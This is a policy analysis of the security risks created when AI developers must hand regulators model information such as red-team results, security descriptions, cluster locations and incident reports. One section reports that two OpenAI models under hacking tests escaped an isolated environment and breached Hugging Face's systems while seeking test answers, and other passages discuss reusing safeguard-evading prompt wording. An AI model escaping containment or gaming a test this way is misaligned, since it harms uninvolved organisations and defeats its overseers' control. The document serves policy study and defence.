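# Information security risks of mandatory reporting and licensing for AI models

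## What reporting, registration and licensing rules ask of AI developers

Mandatory reporting, registration and licensing rules require companies that build powerful AI models to give public authorities information about them, enter them in an official list, or get permission before training, releasing or exporting them. China's first filing requirement dates from 2022, and the United States, the European Union and several US states have since adopted their own rules. Lawmakers want developers to disclose how much computing power went into a model, which dangerous tasks it can perform and how well they guard it, because developers hold nearly all of this information.

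Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want much of the information these rules require. Once a company hands it over, the regulator must also keep it safe, and often so must the outside testers, auditors and contractors the regulator works with. Hackers can break into the systems of any organization that holds a copy, a court can force it to disclose the information, and its own staff can leak it.

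### What leaves the developer

For security, the useful distinction between these rules is what the company sends out, which may be an entry in a list, a report, a full application file or the model itself.

Registration requires the least of developers. They enter themselves or their models in an official list and don't need an official's approval. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill now before Congress, a large developer would file a statement with the Department of Commerce that gives its names and addresses, three contact people and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Little of this information would help an attacker. Building or running a frontier model (the bill's term for the largest general-purpose models) without a current statement would cost $10,000 a day. The filing is therefore a condition of doing business,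 but it is still registration because the clause has no step at which an official assesses the model and approves or rejects it.

A reporting rule legally requires a developer to give a public authority specified information about a model, its testing, its security or an incident. Some reports are due on a schedule and others when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act requires both kinds. Every three months, a developer must submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and the model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring.

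A report's sensitivity depends on its contents. The 2023 US executive order on AI covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could also seriously help with attacks or weapons. Their developers had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to elicit harmful behaviour. For example, testers might ask a model for a working software exploit, rephrase the request when it refuses, and record which attempts succeed. These results are capability information, evidence of which dangerous tasks a model can do and how well. The order also required a security description, an account of the physical, technical and personnel measures that protect the model.

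Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train, release or export a model until an authority gives permission. The developer submits a full application so that officials have grounds for a decision, and they can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. Export controls work this way. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to transfer two of its models abroad or to foreign nationals.

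China's Interim Measures for generative AI services provide for a security assessment and a "filing". In practice the filing comes close to a licence, though its name suggests registration, because a company waits for the regulator to clear its service before opening it to the public.

Pre-release access lets government or outside testers use a model before the developer releases it. All or part of the model itself leaves the company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, already reviews models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and, more recently, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

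Such access exposes more if testers receive the model weights, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The FRONTIER Act defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that helps determine how the model turns input into output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Testers do not always need the weights, since they can send questions to the model on the developer's servers. The developer can cut that connection at any time, but it cannot take back weights that someone has copied.

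### Which models the rules catch

Most of these laws do not apply to small developers because they cover only models above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can calculate it before testing the model, and an official can check it against hardware and electricity records.

The thresholds for training computation differ by a factor of ten. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, as the 2023 order did for most models. A common estimate of the operations needed to train today's language models is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³),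 or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have to notify the EU but would have no duties under California's law. A model can also cross the FRONTIER Act's threshold after its first training run, because the Act counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Some laws also set financial thresholds. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Few companies meet both thresholds, so a regulator's archive would be small, and nearly every document in it would concern one of the most capable models in existence.

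### The regimes in December 2026

The United States still has no federal statute on frontier models, but it has had two very different presidential orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 lasted until 20 January 2025, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule under the earlier order but never finished it. The 2026 order asks developers to let federal agencies examine new models but does not require them to.

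California, New York and Illinois have gone further, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. In them, a safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The incident reports and confidential risk summaries give regulators new secret information, while the published frameworks do not.

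Rules and schemes that move information from AI developers to public authorities, December 2026:

| Regime | What developers hand over | To whom | From when | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order and proposed Commerce rule | Training activity, red-team results, security descriptions | Department of Commerce | Order signed 30 October 2023, rescinded 20 January 2025; rule never final | Yes, while the order stood |
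| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Notice of crossing the compute threshold; serious-incident reports; technical documentation on request | European Commission's AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; published framework | Office of Emergency Services; the public | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
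| New York RAISE Act | Registration; incident reports; published framework | Office within the Department of Financial Services; the public | 1 January 2027; registration from November 2026 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports; published framework; material for outside audits | State authorities; auditors; the public | Disclosure duties from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it | Federal agencies, among them the National Security Agency | Signed 2 June 2026; framework due 1 August 2026 | No |
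| US export-licence letter to Anthropic | Licence application before any transfer of two named models abroad or to foreign nationals | Department of Commerce | 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June 2026 | Yes, for one company |
| China's algorithm and generative-AI filings | Algorithm type and self-assessment; security assessment for generative services | Cyberspace Administration of China | 1 March 2022 (algorithms); 15 August 2023 (generative AI) | Yes, for public services that can sway opinion |

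Authorities may end up holding more than routine filings. In Europe, the AI Office can demand further information and has begun to do so. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the office had sent developers requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. According to Euronews, the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not verified that part.

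The "No" beside Executive Order 14409 is open to dispute. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. It notes that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a participating company gives up. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, which is much of what a licensing authority would ask for.

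Three federal proposals would make more of this compulsory. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 and now with House committees, would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days with a model before release, along with information on its training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act would combine registration and incident reports with government-licensed auditors. Two representatives and four cosponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. A draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and warn the department of imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico's reporting.

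None of the three bills has passed, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier-model rules but, with a Republican president in office, considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

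### Oversight and the copies it creates

Information security has three aims, and a regulator's files can fail on each. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, and it is lost when an intruder copies a red-team report. Integrity means that nobody can alter the information unnoticed. An attacker who changed a test result in a licence file could get a dangerous model approved or a rival's safe model delayed. Availability means that people can use a system when they need it, which a ransomware attack would prevent if it locked an incident portal during an emergency. Confidentiality is the hardest of the three to restore, because backups can usually repair a locked or falsified database but cannot undo a disclosure.

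Regulators cannot avoid the security risk by asking for no information, because they need more than a company's summary to check its claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind California's law. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

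However, oversight creates more copies of sensitive information, and one company's secrets could reach a dozen or more organisations with very different security budgets. Under the FRONTIER Act, an incident report would go to the Commerce Department and every state attorney general who opts in. An annual auditor would have access to unredacted records, although the developer could require the auditor to read them on its premises. The largest developers would also open their records to a licensed verification body, which could subcontract parts of the work.

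The developer would hold the same secrets if no regulator existed, and thieves could try to steal them from the developer. The relevant measure is therefore the added risk, which is how much one more custodian increases the chance or size of a loss. It depends partly on aggregation, the gathering of many developers' information in one place, where one breach exposes all of it. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern even about the voluntary order of 2026, because sensitive model details and cyber-threat data concentrated in federal systems could become a target.

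## What an attacker could do with the reported information

The risk from an extra copy of the reported information depends on what it contains and who gets it. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, a competing developer and a stock trader would look for different things in a regulator's files, and a page that is very useful to one of them could be useless to the others.

### Stealing, misusing and building a model

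Leaked information can help someone steal a model, misuse an existing one, or build a new one. Arguments about leaks often fail to separate these harms. For example, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national lists of frontier models, warns in a single sentence that malicious actors could recreate a model, misuse it, or sabotage and steal from competitors. These acts require very different resources, so different people can commit them.

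To steal a model's weights, a thief has to break into the developer's systems, find the weights and get them out unnoticed. Knowing the defences helps at every stage. The thief may also choose which company to target based on what its model can do, but that information doesn't help with the break-in.

An attacker doesn't need to break in to misuse a model that is already on sale. Anyone with an account can send it requests, so the useful information is what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. If that information leaked, a small criminal group could act on it the same day.

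Building a frontier model takes chips, electricity, engineers and a lot of money. A leaked training recipe is therefore nearly useless to a criminal group without those resources, but it could save a rival developer or a state-backed laboratory months of failed experiments. Attackers could also use reported information to attack a data centre or to trade on an unannounced release date.

The information that reporting, registration and licensing rules collect falls into six kinds. The last column gives rough judgments, not measurements.

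| Kind of information | Who would want it most | What they gain | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security descriptions | Rival states, skilled criminal groups | Help in stealing a model | Until the developer changes its defences, often months or years |
| Location and power of computing clusters | Rival states, competitors | Targets for sabotage or spying; an estimate of what the owner can train | Location: the life of the building. Power: until the next expansion |
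| Capability information | Criminal groups, rival states | Help in misusing a model; a reason to steal a particular one | Months, until newer models openly do the same |
| Training methods and other trade secrets | Competitors, rival states | Help in building a model | Months to a few years |
| Incident reports | Any attacker | Knowledge of a flaw that may still be open | Days or weeks, longer where users are slow to install the fix |
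| Plans and dates with market value | Traders, competitors | Profit, or a head start | Until the public announcement |

### Where the value lies and how it decays

Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023), a commentary on the first federal reporting duties, compares a developer to a jewellery shop that is safe largely because thieves have to guess at its precautions. A government file on how a developer guards its model weights would remove much of that guesswork and give intruders a route to the machines that store the weights.

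Some reported details would save an attacker more guessing than others. A spy learns little from the fact that staff log in with hardware keys, because many careful companies do the same. A list of the twenty people who can approve a copy of the weights would be more useful. McKernon and colleagues count the identities of people with access among the hazardous items, because those people could become targets. Some details also stay useful for longer, because a company can change a password in a minute but needs much more time to move a server room or replace trusted staff.

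The 2023 order also covered computing clusters, groups of machines in one data centre that can work together on training. Under its interim criteria, owners had to report the location and total power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Brookings is more concerned here with war than with theft. A state that wanted to disable American computing could use the database as a target list, and would try to copy it long before any conflict. McKernon and colleagues add the risks of physical attack and espionage, and note that hardware details could make it easier to break into a particular data centre. They would leave those details out of a registry.

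A competitor could also use computing power figures to gauge a company's ambitions. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, it would take 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the order's duties for most models began. A competitor who knew the cluster's size and when it started running could estimate the largest model its owner might have trained by any later date.

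Training methods, architecture and data sources are most useful to people who can afford to train a model. A new architecture can bring a sudden jump in capability, so McKernon and colleagues advise registry officials to be extremely cautious about storing anything that could advance frontier models. Copyright holders would also want to see a list of data sources, because it could expose the developer to lawsuits.

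Competitors often catch up without any leak. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind apparently had a stronger one, Gopher, seven months later. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, although later research suggests that their method falls short of the original. These cases are old, and Anderljung and colleagues caution that they may not be typical, but they suggest that a training secret gives its owner a lead of only months.

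Model weights can spread faster than the knowledge of how to make them. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, where people could download them without needing to know how the model was trained.

Reported plans and dates are useful to an attacker only until they become public. A release date, a delay or a pending licence decision can move the share prices of a developer's suppliers and investors, so the government's file could attract thieves with no interest in AI models. Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from public access after the export controls of June 2026 and restored them once the government lifted the controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). A trader who saw the file early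 would have had two chances to buy or sell before everyone else, and a competitor could have used the same notice to court Anthropic's customers.

### Capability information without the model

A test report can be hazardous even though it contains no weights to run, because it shows an attacker that a task is feasible and which model to target.

An attacker benefits from knowing that a model can do a task, because failed attempts don't prove that it can't. Suppose that a model completes a task in 5 per cent of attempts. The probability that ten attempts in a row all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and many people would then conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who had read the developer's test results would know that it can. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for highly toxic molecules and got more than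 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Someone who hears only that number, without seeing any of the molecules, still learns that the approach works.

An attacker could also use the reported information to choose a target. A regulator would hold results for several models on similar tasks, so an attacker who obtained them could see which model performs best. They could then buy access to that model and misuse it, or try to steal its weights if it is still unreleased.

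Developers often run these tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) says it estimates a model's maximum hacking ability without the classifiers that block high-risk activity in its products. The results therefore show roughly how capable a stolen copy would be, because it would run without those classifiers.

Much of this information is already public. In the same statement, OpenAI said that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code, partly to help defenders judge the threat. A secret file adds to the risk only if it contains details that aren't public, such as success rates for each task or results for a model that outsiders don't know about.

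Developers attach conditions to sharing such material. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy on models that pose a serious public risk. The company may give governments the model's relevant characteristics, evaluation results and plans to reduce the risk, if confidentiality and security are adequate.

### Hard cases

The sensible comparison is with what an attacker could learn without the regulator's file. It settles some cases easily and leaves others open.

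An attacker would learn nothing new from a benchmark score in a government database if the developer had already published it in its system card, the public document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The attacker might learn more from the outcome of each test item, which McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report where possible so that officials can analyse the results in more detail. An attacker could do the same analysis and see which dangerous tasks the model completed.

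If a report says that red-team testers got past a safeguard, an attacker who reads it learns that a gap exists, for example in the filters on chemistry questions. The exact wording that worked is far more useful, because an attacker can reuse it without understanding why it works. It should become less useful once the developer closes the gap, but it may also work on another company's model, and that company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. A report that the regulator has marked as resolved could therefore still help someone attack another company's model.

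Keeping a large data centre's address out of a register would protect little, because satellites can photograph its halls, cooling plant and power lines. A photograph does not show which company rents the machines, which model they are training or whether the weights are stored there, so an entry that links the address to those facts gives a thief or saboteur new information. The address alone can be sensitive when a developer rents space in an ordinary commercial data centre, because a photograph would not distinguish that building from its neighbours.

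### Incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

An incident report may be the most dangerous document a regulator receives, but usually only for a short time. While a flaw remains unfixed, an attacker could use a detailed report to break into any organisation that has it. Once all of them have installed the fix, the report is of little use to an attacker.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not intended, while looking for the answers to their test. The news came out in stages, and most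 of the dates here come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | JFrog, maker of the software | An earlier flaw, which OpenAI's models had used inside its research systems |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face's account of a breach by an unidentified AI agent |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | The likely involvement of OpenAI's models |
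| By 21 July | JFrog | The separate flaw that had let the models reach the internet |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's role, and a flaw in a third-party product that OpenAI did not name |
| 28 July | The public | The product's name, Artifactory |
| Early August | A security conference | Some of OpenAI's findings |
| 26 August | The public | A detailed account, including warning signs from May |

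How much a disclosure helps attackers depends partly on whether the flaw has been fixed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described the software only by type and said it was working with the vendor on a patch. When it named Artifactory a week later, the patch was finished or nearly finished. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the vendor, JFrog, had confirmed a fix. If OpenAI had named Artifactory on 21 July, attackers would have known where to look while JFrog was still working on the patch. OpenAI published a step-by-step account in late August, 36 days after its first statement.

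A flaw can remain dangerous after a fix is released. JFrog could protect customers on its own cloud service, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the new version. Such customers may have little time to do so. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), dated 28 August, concerns a later flaw in the same product. Five days later, on 2 September, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added that flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

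A short legal deadline can require a company to report a flaw before it is patched. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July. Under a 72-hour rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act, its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it said that work on the patch was continuing. A fully detailed report could have placed a description of an unpatched flaw in a commercial product in the files of every agency that received it.

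Secrecy also made the intruder harder to identify. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not publicly share its indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which other organisations could recognise the same intruder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the companies connected the breach to OpenAI's models when they found that the models had taken credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. They did so by exchanging the sort of detail that would be dangerous if leaked.

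The main argument against treating withholding information as the safe choice is the value of sharing it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among its proposals, and includes near misses and vulnerabilities as well as completed attacks.

An AI regulator would also have joined a fairly long list of organisations that held information about the breach. ETV Bharat reported that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about it and brought in outside specialists. OpenAI had told JFrog about the flaws, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, and arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models behaved. Each had only part of the information, but several had details that an attacker would have wanted in July.

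### The case for compulsory incident reports

State law may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, tests the breach against the California, New York and Illinois laws. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of these require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

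The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find every element debatable. The models broke their restrictions, but the public did not know whether they had tried to hide doing so. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

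Arnold and Llerena object that such a law gets the order of events wrong, because officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the public is in greater danger, until they have the facts that a report would supply. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed.

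Proponents want these reports to be compulsory because companies may be reluctant to disclose their failures. A voluntary system also discourages disclosure, since a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

OpenAI's own timeline supports the argument for earlier reports. An internal team noticed models reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, recounts that the public learned of this three months later, from the report in which the company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A law that requires reports only after injury or large losses would probably not have covered those signals.

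The incident is weaker evidence that voluntary disclosure fails, because OpenAI published a long account of it without a clear duty to do so. But Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its role. An incident with no outside victim might never have become public.

Arnold and Llerena want more sensitive reports than current state laws require, which is little more than a date and a brief summary. Officials would learn how the test environment worked, how long the breach went unnoticed, which safeguards the company planned for a restart, and what remained uncertain about its security. Together, these details would describe the company's current security and its known gaps. Arnold and Llerena accept that information hazards are real and call for clear confidentiality rules, but they insist that outside experts need enough detail to examine safety failures.

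Part of the proposal would ease this conflict. If rapid reporting would interfere with repairs, a company could send a simple notice first and a thorough report after resolving the incident. This is meant to let staff concentrate on the repairs, and it would also keep the details of an unfixed flaw out of government files. However, officials with only the simple notice could not warn other users of the same software.

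### Aggregation

A document's sensitivity also depends on what other information an attacker can combine it with, because items that are harmless on their own can together reveal a list of targets.

Suppose eight developers each tell a regulator which outside product they use to manage software packages. A single answer would be of little interest to an attacker, but if six developers name the same product and a serious flaw in it becomes public, an attacker who has all the answers would know which six companies to attack before they install the fix.

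Storing the developers' security descriptions together also improves an attacker's odds of finding a weak developer. Suppose that each of the eight has a 10 per cent chance of a serious weakness that its description would reveal. Stealing one description then gives the attacker a 10 per cent chance of finding such a weakness, while stealing all eight gives a 57 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of finding at least one. One is enough for an attacker who would accept any frontier model. The calculation assumes that the weaknesses are independent, but shared suppliers make them correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one developer is weak and raises the chance that several are weak at once.

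Combined records can also reveal the state of an industry. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but the documentation that Anderljung and colleagues cite suggests DeepMind had developed the model by December 2020. Anyone who relied on the announcements would have thought DeepMind was a year further behind than it was. A register with both companies' training dates would have shown the true gap, even though neither date helps anyone build a model.

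A rival state could use the reported information to decide how much to spend on catching up. McKernon and colleagues warn that shared data could also encourage a race in which companies weaken safety measures to reach a milestone first. Old reports remain somewhat useful to an attacker. Last year's cluster sizes may be out of date, but several years of them show how fast each company is growing.

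The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of the quantities and locations of nuclear material around the world. McKernon and colleagues report that only authorised staff and member states can see most of it, because public access could help thieves and saboteurs. An AI regulator's records could also be more sensitive together than separately. If the regulator graded each document on its own, it might mark most of them as low-risk and give the combined file too little protection.

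## The argument that a regulator's copy adds risk

A Brookings commentary of 22 November 2023 argues that two reporting duties in President Biden's AI order, signed three weeks earlier, would weaken the security of American AI. One covers the measures that protect model weights, and the other covers the location and power of large computing clusters. The commentary advises the Commerce Department to write its rules assuming that foreign governments will steal whatever the department collects.

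The case against a detailed government database depends on four claims:

- The information would help someone attack a developer or a data centre.
- The government will not keep the information safe.
- Attackers could not easily get the same information elsewhere.
- Collecting the information does less good than losing it would do harm.

Most of the commentary concerns attackers and the government's record. Brookings argues only that the government has no inherent need for such databases, and asks whether the security risks outweigh the benefits. It does not discuss other routes to the information, but the argument works only if the information is hard to get elsewhere, because a second copy adds little risk if anyone can already get the first. The claims can also hold for some items and not others, so they might be a good reason not to require reporting of guard rotas, for example, but not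 a reason to exempt a training date.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the order's reporting duties permanent (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal's details make the four claims easier to test. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, would have collected the reports.

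A company would have had to notify BIS of any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, including runs planned for the next six months. Anyone acquiring a cluster would also have had to notify BIS if it could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and its machines exchanged data at over 300 gigabits per second. The order's interim criteria had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second, so the proposal covered somewhat fewer clusters. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which have a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

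Brookings had complained that companies would not know how to count operations, or whether to include test runs. The proposal addressed part of this by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and applying the threshold to a single training run. Under that wording, a company could do six separate runs of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, 5.4 × 10²⁶ in total, without having to notify anyone.

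Companies would send notices four times a year. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, would list everything the company planned until 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have 14 days to complete an answer that BIS found incomplete and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. After reporting an activity, a company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so its file would cover at least two years.

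The questions had to address four topics:

- training that was under way or planned, and the physical and digital protections around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

BIS could ask about other matters as well, so nobody could tell from the rule alone how detailed the files would become.

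Companies would email their quarterly notices to an address printed in the rule. Their detailed answers would go to BIS in whatever form it prescribed, so the proposal did not commit companies to emailing red-team results. But the notices alone would show who was planning a very large training run, which a competitor or a trader would like to know. A public address and a predictable exchange of questions would also make forgery easier. An attacker who sent convincing follow-up questions in BIS's name a few days after a filing date might persuade a company to send its answers to the attacker.

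BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

By then the bureau had already collected some such information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The White House said that month that the department was already making companies report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that this apparently referred to the survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the rule, describes the survey as a pilot. The bureau sent it more than seven months before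 asking for advice on storing such information. It had experience to draw on, however, because it had long surveyed defence industries under the same law, which makes the answers confidential.

The Institute for Law and AI judged from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting duties would last unless the next administration ended them. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule.

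Neither BIS nor the companies appear to have said publicly what happened to the survey answers. Revoking an order does not delete the reports already made under it. If BIS kept them, they were nearly three years old by December 2026. The test results would now be of little use to an attacker, but many of the data centres would still be at the same addresses. Any files that remain could still be stolen, even though the government lost its main reason for using them in January 2025.

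### Security that survives disclosure

According to Brookings, a basic principle of security is that owners should not reveal too much about how they protect an asset. Cryptographers have taught nearly the opposite since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in the 1880s. They hold that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If that is right, a developer's defences were already poor if they fail once somebody reads about them.

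The principle works well for ciphers because all the secrecy is in the key. Anyone can read the specification of a modern cipher, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. If someone steals the key, its owner can quickly generate another.

A guard rota has no key. If it shows that nobody watches the loading bay between 3.00 and 3.20 in the morning, a thief who knows this needs no other secret. The company could choose patrol times at random each day, which would make the day's schedule work rather like a key. But it would need enough guards to do so, and it could not move its doors and cameras every day.

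The principle also fits unpatched systems badly. Suppose a security description says which version of a file-transfer program the company uses, and a researcher then publishes a flaw in that version. An attacker who has the description knows to try that flaw. The company ought to install the fix, but large companies usually have some fixes waiting because they must test them first. Until the fix is installed, it helps that outsiders do not know which software the company runs.

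Kerckhoffs's principle is a good aim for designers, but it poorly describes the defences a company has at a given time. It does show which parts of a security description are fairly safe to share. A developer would lose little if a thief learned that it encrypts its weights and requires two people to approve each copy. It would lose much more if the thief also learned which software versions it runs and which weaknesses hired testers found last month.

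Publishing a design also lets many people look for flaws in it. The Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a related warning from supporters of open-source AI that the order might limit the public's ability to detect vulnerabilities in critical models. A confidential report to a regulator brings little of this benefit. The few officials who read it may notice an obvious weakness, but the company doesn't get the years of public scrutiny that make people trust a published cipher.

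### The government as custodian

The Brookings commentary argues that officials may fail to protect the files even if they know how valuable the files are. It cites two large breaches of government databases, one federal and one in the state of Maine. It blames old technology, small security budgets and insecure outside software, and accepts that the staff do their best.

Those databases are only partly comparable to an AI regulator's files. They held records on more than a million people in Maine and tens of millions in the federal case, and agencies use such records in everyday work. The Commerce files would have covered at most about 15 companies, and a small team could have kept them on a few computers with no internet connection. Two breaches are also weak evidence of how often agencies lose sensitive files, since agencies that keep their files safe do not make the news. Developers have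 security failures too, such as the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026.

However, isolated files are hard to use. Companies send in answers and corrections every quarter, and BIS wanted the information to advise on defence purchases and threats from abroad. Officials in other departments would need at least some of the findings, and each transfer adds another chance of a leak. A small file can also attract very capable thieves. Even if it is useless to criminals who sell stolen identities, a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get it.

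The government also has less help with cybersecurity than it did in 2023. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut the staff of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House's latest budget proposal would cut a further $700 million from the agency's budget. CISA would not have held the Commerce files, but weaker federal defences make it harder to trust any agency with such files.

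None of this justifies treating theft as certain, though the assumption is useful for planning because it makes officials ask how much harm each item would do if someone stole it. Used as a forecast, it greatly exaggerates the added risk unless the chance of theft is close to 100 per cent.

### Calculating the added risk

How much risk a regulator's copy adds depends on how well both the regulator and the developer protect their copies. All the percentages below are hypothetical.

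Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing a file to theft, and the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy. If the two losses are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one happens is 14.5 per cent. The regulator's copy adds 4.5 percentage points of risk rather than 5 because in some years the file would have been stolen from the developer anyway.

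In general, if *d* is the developer's chance of loss and *r* is the regulator's, the added risk is *r* × (1 − *d*).

| Developer's yearly chance of loss | Regulator's yearly chance of loss | Chance that at least one loses the file | Added by the regulator's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% | 4.95 points |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |
| 60% | 5% | 62% | 2 points |
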